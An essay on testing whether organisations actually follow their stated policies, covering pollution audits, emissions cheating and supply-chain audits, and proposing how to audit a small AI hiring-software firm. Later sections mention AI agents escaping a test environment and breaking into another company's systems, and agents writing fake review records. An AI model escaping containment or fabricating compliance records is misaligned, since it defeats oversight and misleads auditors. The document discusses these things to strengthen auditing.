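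Apps often send data through code that their developers did not write. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues tested 5,855 free children's apps for *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018) and found that 19% collected identifiers or other personal information through third-party components whose terms prohibited their use in children's apps. A small developer can add an advertising component in an afternoon without learning what it collects, and so make its privacy policy false without intending to mislead users.

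Recording an app's traffic does not show what happens to the data after it arrives. It would not have exposed Everalbum, which broke its promise to delete photos by keeping them on its servers. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a company follows most of its internal rules. An outsider can see that an app sends a user's location to an advertiser, but not whether someone at the company was supposed to review that decision and never did.

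### Volkswagen on the road

Tests of a product in ordinary use can also expose a firm that passes every official test. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid well under $100,000 for the work. The results appeared the next year in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

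Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so the equipment or the driving was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

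The engineers could not tell from the exhaust why the Volkswagens did so badly, because a faulty part might have had the same effect. California's regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency investigated, and Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. In September 2015, more than a year after the engineers reported their results, the company admitted that its software recognized laboratory tests and cut emissions fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues examined about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a possible cheating function in more than 400.

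The road test measured the outcome the rule was meant to control, so it could have detected means-ends decoupling as well as it detected cheating. It worked because the law set a numerical limit. Testing three cars was enough to show that something was wrong with two models, but not how common the problem was across the industry.

### Undercover requests for shell companies

An investigator can test rules about how staff treat customers by posing as a customer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this in *Global Shell Games* (2014) to test firms that set up companies for clients. Criminals use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide who owns money, so international standards call for verifying the identity of the people behind a new company.

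The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails under false names to about 3,700 of these firms in more than 180 countries, asking for a company and for confidentiality. Some emails resembled an ordinary business inquiry, while others contained signs of corruption or links to terrorism. The researchers randomly assigned which firm got which email, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

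Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification. This includes 22% that asked for none and 26% that asked for some, but not the certified documents that the standards call for. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

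Official records would have given a different impression, since tax havens had the worse reputation and many rich countries had endorsed the standards. But a firm that asked for no identification was not necessarily breaking its own country's law. United States law, for example, generally did not require these firms to identify a company's owners. In such cases, governments had endorsed standards internationally that they did not require firms to follow at home.

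The experiment also covered only part of what each firm does. The researchers stopped before buying a company, so a firm that asked for no identification in its first emails might have asked for a passport later. Firms that never replied may have been suspicious or busy. An undercover customer also sees only how a firm deals with customers. The New York Comptroller's test calls to the 311 hotline, for example, could not have shown how the city reviewed bias audits.

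### Employees who know

An insider may know both what the firm promised and what it did. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, industry-specific regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

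Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports that a company has defrauded the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The law matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% in industries where the law rarely applies. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities after coming forward.

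The study could cover only discovered frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same researchers estimated how many remain hidden by looking at former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed in 2002. New auditors and others examined those companies unusually closely and exposed more old frauds. The researchers concluded that only about a third of frauds at large listed companies are normally detected.

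The US government has used the False Claims Act against contractors that misstated their cybersecurity. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over a self-reported score. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* cites the case as an example of inflated scores. The company had reported 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142, but it did not correct the government's database until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

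The case against LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, apparently began without an insider. LOGZONE gave its own security a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, and government assessors gave it −170 in 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144, having received $682,193 under the two Navy contracts involved (Arnold & Porter, *Not So Perfect*, 2026). *Not So Perfect* says the two scores were less than four months apart, but the dates it gives are more than two years apart. LOGZONE's security could have changed in that time, although the government alleged that required controls were missing from May 2021 to March 2025. These are allegations, and nobody has determined liability (Justice Department, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*).

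Such settlements are rare. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) reports that LOGZONE's was the first of its kind to become public in the fiscal year, more than eight months after the year began. The law also covers only government money, so if the invented firm sold its software only to supermarkets, an engineer who exposed the missing bias reviews could not claim a reward.

Small firms pose two more problems for whistleblowing. In a company of 60 people, the chief executive could probably guess who had spoken to a regulator. An insider also has to know both what the company promised and what it does. At the invented firm, the sales team knows what the company promised in its policy and the engineers know that nobody runs a bias review, so neither team can report the mismatch until they talk to each other.

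### What each method can test

The table rates each method against the four steps where a framework can fail. The costs are rough comparisons, except for the DoD's estimate.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Written? | Turned into controls? | Operated? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of documents, as in the HIPAA audits | Policies, plans and records from the firm | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the records are honest and complete | No |
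| Outside assessment with verification, as in High defense assessments | Records, staff and systems | High, up to about $118,000 in the DoD's estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes, for what assessors examine | Only if they also measure results |
| Comparison of an app with its privacy policy | The public app and policy | Low per app once the software exists | Yes, for public policies | No | Partly, but not on the firm's servers | No |
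| Test in ordinary use, as with Volkswagen | The product and measuring equipment | Low to moderate | No | No | Only indirectly | Yes, if the rule sets a measurable limit |
| Undercover request | A way to contact staff as a customer | Low, but it requires deception | No | No | Yes, for dealings with customers | No |
| Insider's report | An employee who knows the claim and the practice | Low for outsiders, often high for the employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if the employee has seen the results |

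## When do auditors find the gap, and when do they miss it?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists studied how often these auditors missed violations. They also changed the arrangement for about half of the factories, chosen at random, and false reports became much rarer.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. Most made textiles, and all were small or medium-sized by the regulator's definition, with less than about $2 million of capital investment. Each plant had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state regulator.

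A plant could hire whichever auditor it expected to be lenient, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed members with science and engineering degrees, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its staff barely reviewed them.

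In 2009 the researchers and the regulator changed how audits worked at 233 of the plants and left the other 240 as they were. The researchers assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how close their readings came to the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

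Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some plants under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not expect them. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but back-checkers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor could write down a number just below the limit without measuring anything, and it was unlikely to attract attention.

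The table covers all eight pollutants. The first two rows follow from the study's estimates, and the last two from simple division.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Largest share of violations the auditors can have caught | 35% | 86% |
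| Smallest chance that a reading reported as legal was over the limit | 34% | 8% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors underreported violations by about 29 percentage points. Under the new one, the shortfall was about 5 points, a reduction of roughly 80%. The third row shows the auditors' figure divided by the back-checkers' figure. This ratio is an upper limit because some readings that auditors reported as violations may have been legal.

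The auditors' errors mostly favored the plants. Day-to-day changes in emissions could explain a single reading that differs from its back-check, but they would make readings too high about as often as too low. Plants also knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters properly that day. That might explain part of the difference under the old arrangement, but it cannot easily explain why the difference nearly disappeared under the new one, since those plants also knew the dates.

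In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new one. The same people were more honest when a plant could not replace them and somebody might check their work, so better auditors do not explain the change either.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were also polluting less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. But the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old arrangement made it look larger, and with the highest 1% of readings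 capped, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because the regulator was unlikely to act on accurate audits of the others. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

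### Which part of the new arrangement worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. They added the accuracy bonuses a year later, but for every plant in the treatment group at once. Reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, although actual pollution seems to have been falling. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed that season.

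There is also tentative evidence that back-checks make auditors more accurate. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at one of their clients became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement, probably because they realized that someone could check those plants too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A better-paid auditor can still invent readings if no one checks them. Back-checks help less if plants can still hire the most lenient firm, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A regulator that copied only one part therefore shouldn't expect false reports to fall by 80%.

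The new arrangement also did nothing about plants that filed no report. Around 30% of plants in each group did not file in a typical year, and some claimed the rule did not apply to them, much as employers in New York did. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have colluded with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

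Vendors usually choose and pay the examiners for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so these audits have the same conflict of interest, though the size of the problem may be very different. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the study that the audits were unreliable, so the study's error rate is a poor estimate for accountants who examine software firms. It is also harder to back-check a judgment than a smokestack measurement, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a firm's risk assessment is good enough.

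### Who inspects the factory

In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later the factory burned and hundreds of workers died. Some could not escape because the emergency exits were locked and the windows had bars, which the standard forbids. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite this case as a reason to study auditors.

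The study covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The factories supplied well-known brands, and the auditors checked for problems such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The statistical model compared audits of the same factory with one another, so a factory that was always badly run could not distort the results.

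| Difference between audits | Average difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more (2%) |
| The team was all women instead of all men | 0.35 more (about 5%) |
| The team was mixed instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| The supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |

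More experienced teams also reported more violations. By the model's rounded figures, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company reported about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Experience beyond roughly nine years brought no further increase. Courses in practical skills, such as spotting manipulated payroll records, made a clear difference, but a graduate degree did not. Auditors reported slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

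Most of these effects are small. If they multiply, as the model assumes, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer, or about one fewer per audit. Whether that matters depends on the violation, since overlooking a locked fire exit is more serious than overlooking a missing first-aid kit.

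The study is correlational, and nobody checked these audits' findings afterward. A team that reported more violations may have found more real problems, or may have written up trivial ones that another team would have let pass. The company did not assign auditors at random, so something the researchers could not measure may have affected both the choice of team and the result. The company said it assigned them by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which gave the researchers no particular reason to suspect that it sent certain people to bad factories. Social auditors told the researchers that the mostly female workforce talked more openly to women, which is a plausible explanation for the difference between all-male and other teams, but the data do not include the workers' sex and so cannot confirm it.

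The 8% difference linked to who paid for the audit is much smaller than the Gujarat result, but the two figures measure different things. In the supply-chain audits, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a factory that paid could not easily choose a lenient auditor. Nobody independently measured violations at these factories either, so we don't know how many the buyer-paid audits missed.

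Short and colleagues also found that companies that buy these audits rarely try to influence who is on the team. Some managers at auditing companies preferred to send the same auditors back to a factory because they worked faster in one they knew. Rotating auditors may therefore cost a little more, but a company buying an audit can ask for it without waiting for a regulator to reform the market.

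### Certificates and daily work

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a system of policies, responsibilities and reviews but sets no level of performance. Facilities seeking a certificate choose their own certifiers, according to Nemati (2019). ISO 14001 is much older than the AI standard, so researchers have had time to study what certified firms do.

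Some early studies of ISO 14001 found that certified facilities polluted less than uncertified ones, while others found no benefit. In *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler (2009) suggested that these studies had grouped facilities that changed their daily work to meet the standard with those that did just enough to pass the audit.

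To tell them apart, the researchers sent an online survey to all 3,196 holders of the certificate in the United States in 2005 and 2006. They averaged each facility's answers to three questions about how far it had built the standard into its daily operations, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very large extent). About 40% of the certified facilities scored 4 or more, and about 32% scored 3 or less. Nearly 11% reported little or no effort.

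The facilities' environmental managers answered the survey, and they had reason to make the system look good, so the 11% is probably too low. Only 421 certificate holders replied, about 13%, and managers who ignored the standard may well have been less likely to reply. The same managers rated how much their facility's environmental performance had improved. A facility that scored one point higher on daily use scored about 0.2 points higher on improvement, also on a five-point scale, and one that scored a point higher on setting and tracking measurable goals scored about 0.3 points higher. Because managers rated both their practices and the improvement, those who like the standard may overrate both. The researchers had hoped to use official records of toxic emissions instead, but most respondents did not give the number needed to find those records.

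Another study, by Aravind and Christmann, measured implementation by the time and money firms invested in maintaining and updating their systems. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that it found no significant difference in environmental performance between uncertified firms and certified firms that had invested little. Facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. This is still a correlation, since a well-managed facility might both pollute less and take its certificate more seriously.

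Both studies suggest asking a certified vendor how it maintains its written procedures. The invented hiring-software firm could pass its first audit with a procedure that a consultant wrote, and then never open it again. A record of staff revising the bias test after a customer changed its cutoff score would be better evidence that they use the procedure.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that how fully certified firms in China complied depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties the firms expected and the firms' own abilities. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, also argues that outside pressure affects how fully a firm puts the standard into practice, but suggests that more pressure may not always have a proportionate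 effect.

### Regulators who keep watching

Outside pressure can also come from the government. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when a promise to police themselves led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. A firm that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, while one that volunteers may have meant to improve anyway, and close surveillance gives it a reason to follow through.

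Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises to self-regulate, so promises were least reliable from the firms that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. These findings are correlational. Because regulators choose which facilities to watch and firms choose when to make promises, the facilities that did better may have differed in other ways.

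Workplace safety inspections in California provide stronger evidence because the state randomly selected some workplaces for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not picked. Each business had a single site, according to Harvard's 2012 summary of the study. They were therefore not branches of large corporations, which makes the result more relevant to smaller firms than most evidence on compliance.

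Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the uninspected firms and paid 26% less in injury compensation. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or credit ratings. The study measured what happened to workers, so it avoids the main weakness of the ISO 14001 survey. It does not show why injuries fell. An inspector might have pointed out a hazard the owner had overlooked, or the owner might have feared a fine.

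The comparison is limited because harm from AI can be harder to detect. Workers know when they are seriously injured, and the employer's insurer usually does too, but an applicant whom biased software ranks too low gets the same rejection email as everyone else who is turned down. Researchers would therefore have trouble measuring whether inspections had helped.

### When audits improve only the paperwork

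Compared with a factory's first audit, auditors in the supply-chain study found on average 0.9 fewer violations in the second, 2.2 fewer in the third and 2.8 fewer in the fourth. This is probably partly because factories fixed problems and partly because they learned what auditors look for, but the study can't separate the two. The auditing company taught its staff to detect manipulated payroll records, and experienced auditors knew how to tell that a factory used child labor even when no children were there that day, which suggests that some factories prepared for audits by hiding violations.

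Software firms can prepare in similar ways. An auditor who asks for a signed review form for each release gives staff a reason to produce signed forms. They might do the reviews, or they might fill in all the forms the afternoon before the audit. Even sincere staff may spend their time on the form instead of the test. Developers at Jarvers's certified start-up feared this would happen with some of their documentation.

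Frank Wijen described a deeper problem in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), a theoretical article about social and environmental standards. In some fields it is hard to see what firms do, what effect it has and whether conditions have improved. To keep firms in these fields from adopting standards and then ignoring them (policy-practice decoupling), the people who write the standards set detailed, uniform rules and attach strong rewards or penalties. More firms then comply, but the rules may not fit their circumstances, and firms have no room to use a better method they know of. These measures can therefore lead firms to follow the rules without achieving what the rules were meant to achieve (means-ends decoupling).

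Suppose a standard requires every vendor to compare men's and women's average scores before each release and publish the result. An auditor can check this easily, and after a few years every vendor does it. The invented firm passes every time because its averages are equal, although men remain far more likely to get an interview. A looser rule, such as "use a test suited to how customers use the scores", would let a good engineer find the problem. But it would also let a careless one choose the comparison of averages, and an auditor would have to know some statistics to object.

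Wijen suggested that standards should help firms adopt the goal as their own and should allow for local differences. That seems sensible but relies on firms' goodwill, and Short and Toffel found that firms with poor records were the least likely to keep voluntary promises.

The two experiments suggest that the trade-off is smaller when a rule or an inspection regime concerns a harm that outsiders can measure. Gujarat's rules limited the pollution itself, so a plant could choose how to cut its emissions but could not satisfy an honest auditor with better paperwork. In California, researchers could count injuries regardless of what inspectors had asked to see. A rule for hiring software could similarly limit the difference in interview rates between groups at the cutoff each customer actually uses. The vendor could then choose its own tests, but an auditor would need customers' data to see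 whether those tests had worked.

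## How could the gap be tested at a small AI firm?

Suppose the invented hiring-software firm loses a sale and rewrites its policy. It now promises to keep an inventory of every AI system it builds or uses, review each release for bias before customers get it, have a person check every rejection the software recommends, and write a report on every incident. A supermarket chain that may buy the software hires an examiner to find out whether the firm kept these promises from January to June. Auditors in other fields already use most of the steps below, but nobody seems to have published the results of such a test at a small AI firm.

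### Making the promises checkable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim can be checked only if it specifies the version of the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it specifies none of these.

The claim "We review each release" also needs to be more specific. The examiner and the firm might agree on this version: "From 1 January to 30 June, a named reviewer completed the bias test in version 2 of the policy before customers received any change that could alter an applicant's score." With this wording, engineers can't avoid the review by calling a release something else, and a review written after customers received the change doesn't count.

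The examiner can then conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide. In the last case, the examiner names the missing record. Having this third option keeps the examiner from treating every gap as a breach.

| Promise | Record it should leave | Independent source | How staff could fake it | Honest reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | A dated list with an owner for each system | Invoices, expense claims, network logs and the list of components in the code | Leave out tools that would raise questions | Someone began a free trial last week |
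| Review before each release | Test results and a signed decision | The hosting company's log of when each version went live | Write the reviews later and backdate them | The reviewer ran the test but saved nothing |
| Human check of each rejection | Who checked it, when, and what they decided | Customers' copies of the results, and staff login times | Confirm hundreds at once without reading them | The logging software failed for a day |
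| Incident reports | The date, cause and correction | Customer complaints, refunds and emergency fixes | Label incidents as ordinary bugs | Nothing went wrong |

To check the firm's inventory of AI systems, the examiner should first make a separate list from invoices and network logs, before reading the firm's own. If the firm lists seven systems and the examiner finds nine, the other two might be a transcription tool that a salesperson pays for by credit card and a chatbot that engineers use for code. The examiner's list will also have gaps, because a free tool won't appear in the invoices, a tool used on an employee's own phone may not appear in the office network log, and a downloaded model running on the firm's servers may appear in neither. The examiner therefore also needs to look at the code and talk to staff.

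To test whether the firm reviews its releases, the examiner should get the list of releases directly from the company that hosts the software. At a firm of 60, one engineer may control the release log, the review folder and the backups. Zhao asks who writes each record because its reliability depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The examiner then checks that each release has a review and each review has a release. A release without a review suggests a lapse. If a review has no matching release, it may concern a version that never shipped, or someone may have made it up.

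Suppose the firm shipped 20 versions, reviewed 17 before release and two after, and has no record of a review for the remaining one. The examiner could rerun the bias test on three of the 17 archived versions. If a report shows the same pass rate for men and women but the rerun shows different rates, somebody made a mistake or made up the result.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, call such testing by the auditor "direct assessment". In "indirect verification", the firm runs the tests and the auditor checks its evidence. Lam and colleagues consider direct assessment the better protection against rubber-stamping but prefer verification, partly because auditors may be poor judges of their own tests. All six are affiliated with BABL AI, an audit firm, and have used their framework for New York's bias audits. They also consider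 verification more efficient for large audits where the client has an internal audit team. A 60-person firm is unlikely to have one, so having the auditor check all the paperwork and rerun a few tests seems a sensible compromise.

The human checks are easier to fake. A log can show that an employee clicked "confirm", but not that the employee read the application. Someone who confirmed 400 rejections in 20 minutes spent an average of three seconds on each. With the chief executive's permission, the examiner could also plant 30 fictional applicants who are obviously qualified, mark them as rejections and count how many the checkers catch. This would test both whether the checks happen and whether they work, provided the chief executive doesn't warn the staff.

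An empty incident log could mean that nothing went wrong during the half-year or that incidents went unreported. To tell which, the examiner looks for events that should have led to a report. If the firm withdrew a version in March because that version had rejected everyone with a foreign phone number, and there is no report, the records contradict the firm's promise to report incidents.

Interviews can explain gaps in the records if the questions are specific. The examiner could ask the reviewer to open the last review that delayed a release, then separately ask the engineer who shipped that version what happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for leading AI companies, describes audits in which auditors can interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. The interviews would be easier to arrange at the invented firm, which has perhaps five relevant staff.

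### How many records should the examiner check?

The firm's employees confirmed 3,000 rejections in the half-year, too many to reread. If they skipped one check in ten, a random sample of 30 records would have about a 96% chance of including at least one skipped check, because the chance that all 30 are in order is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

| Share of checks that staff skipped | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 10 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 60 |
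|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If the examiner finds no skipped checks among the 30, staff could still plausibly have skipped up to about 10% of all checks. A firm that skipped 5% of its checks would produce a clean sample of 30 about 21% of the time. The highest plausible rate after a clean sample is roughly three divided by the sample size. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the examiner needs 59 clean records, or 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

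The number of records needed depends partly on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the supermarket presumes that the firm complies unless the records show otherwise, 30 clean records leave that presumption in place. But 30 are too few if the firm has to prove that it skips fewer than 5% of its checks.

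With only 20 releases, the examiner should check them all. If two had no review, an examiner who picked ten at random would have a 24% chance of missing both.

The examiner should choose the sample after the period ends, so that staff can't know which records to tidy up. A separate sample from the busiest days also helps. Suppose staff skipped 10% of all checks, every skipped check fell on the busiest days, and those days accounted for a fifth of the checks. Staff would then have skipped half the checks on those days, and a sample of ten records from them would almost certainly include a skipped check.

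A single lapse is not decoupling, so the examiner should report how many lapses occurred and when, along with the verdict. The examiner also needs the reruns and planted applications, because no sample size protects against convincing fakes.

### What AI makes harder

An AI system can change after its review. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors of hiring tools keep updating their software, retraining their models and adjusting thresholds, while regulations are written for a fixed system that an auditor can examine once a year. If the invented firm rents a model from a supplier, the supplier could change the model without the firm releasing anything. The examiner should compare the model version named in each review with the one in the live system's logs. The firm could also rank the same 200 test applications every week and investigate any large change in the order.

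A vendor that builds on other companies' products may not be able to explain its own product. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of software that reads résumés without bias when used alone but contributes to discrimination when a vendor combines it with a particular ranking model and cutoff. They argue that nobody in such a chain can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. They base this on a review of research and law, and did not measure how often it happens. The examiner still has reason to test the finished product with the customer's own settings.

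Research suggests that the examiner could do this without seeing inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. In one experiment, the simulated auditor estimated the difference in average predictions between two groups for 1,650 small models. Extra data and computing power improved the estimates more than access to a model's internal calculations did.

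A second experiment, with 1,500 small models, tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had substituted a model's response to a different question. Access to the models' internal calculations mattered most in that experiment. The models in the first experiment used artificial data with only five inputs, so the results may not apply to commercial hiring software. But an examiner who can submit a few thousand applications through a customer's ordinary account needs less internal access, because the vendor will find it hard to treat the test applications differently from real ones.

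Even a prominent outside investigation can have narrow access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A supermarket is in a stronger position if it settles the examiner's access before signing a contract.

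AI agents cause a different problem because they can do the work and also write the records of it. *Agile V* (2026) describes a "Compliance Auditor" agent that produced six kinds of audit document, including a test log and a risk register, during a project with eight requirements. According to the paper, this usually takes three to five days per project. Saving that time matters to a small firm, and records that software creates during the work may be more accurate than ones an engineer writes from memory. But an agent could also write 20 plausible reviews for releases nobody had reviewed. It could word each one differently, so looking for repeated sentences, which raised suspicions about Delve's reports, might not expose them.

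An agent's own log is also weak evidence that a person approved something. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail system confirms delivery. But the policy requires a separate authorization server to record the approval, and that server's complete log contains none, so the email contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage move, so the verdict is undecidable. At the hiring-software firm, the examiner could ask for approval records from a login system that the agent cannot write to.

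Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that firms keep signed records of what an agent did, since its reasoning and actions otherwise vanish when a session ends. A signature makes later changes to an entry detectable, but as Zhao notes, it cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. The examiner still needs a second source, such as the hosting company's log.

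These proposals for agents are largely untried in real audits. Zhao did not run an agent for the email case. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework Zhao extends, reports tests of separate parts on open-source projects, but not a complete audit or a test on any commercial system.

### Who has to let an outsider check?

The European Union does not require the invented firm to have an outside check, and this will not change when the main duties for hiring software start on 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the relevant part of the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems follow a procedure based on "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with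 the Act's requirements, and checks its development process and its monitoring after the product goes on sale. These are the right checks, but the provider carries them out itself. National authorities can request its documents, but that is not the same as a routine visit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, exempts a product on the market before that date from most of these duties until its design changes significantly. This gives a vendor a reason to describe its updates as minor.

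The amended Act avoids one weakness of New York's law. A provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, must still register it in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Regulators will therefore see who has claimed an exemption, though a provider that never registers will still be hard to find.

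Britain is building a voluntary system of AI auditing that does not oblige vendors to admit auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but judged the market too young for either and chose to develop a profession first. The roadmap reports that auditors often can't get the information they need, because clients worry about confidentiality, put delivery first or do not know what risks their systems pose. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes the group now working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of what information auditors need.

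Singapore has more practical experience. A pilot in early 2025 paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, according to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that belongs to a government agency. The OECD says the pilot became a permanent program that July, with tests that last up to three months and end in a published case study or report. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that it has supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors.

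The program shows that independent testers can examine real products, although it has covered applications from at most 30 companies, which may be unusually willing to be examined. The program tests how an application behaves, so a vendor could do well without following its own release policy. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported a plan to start accrediting testers by the third quarter of 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* lists technical skill, track record, finances and operations among the assessment criteria.

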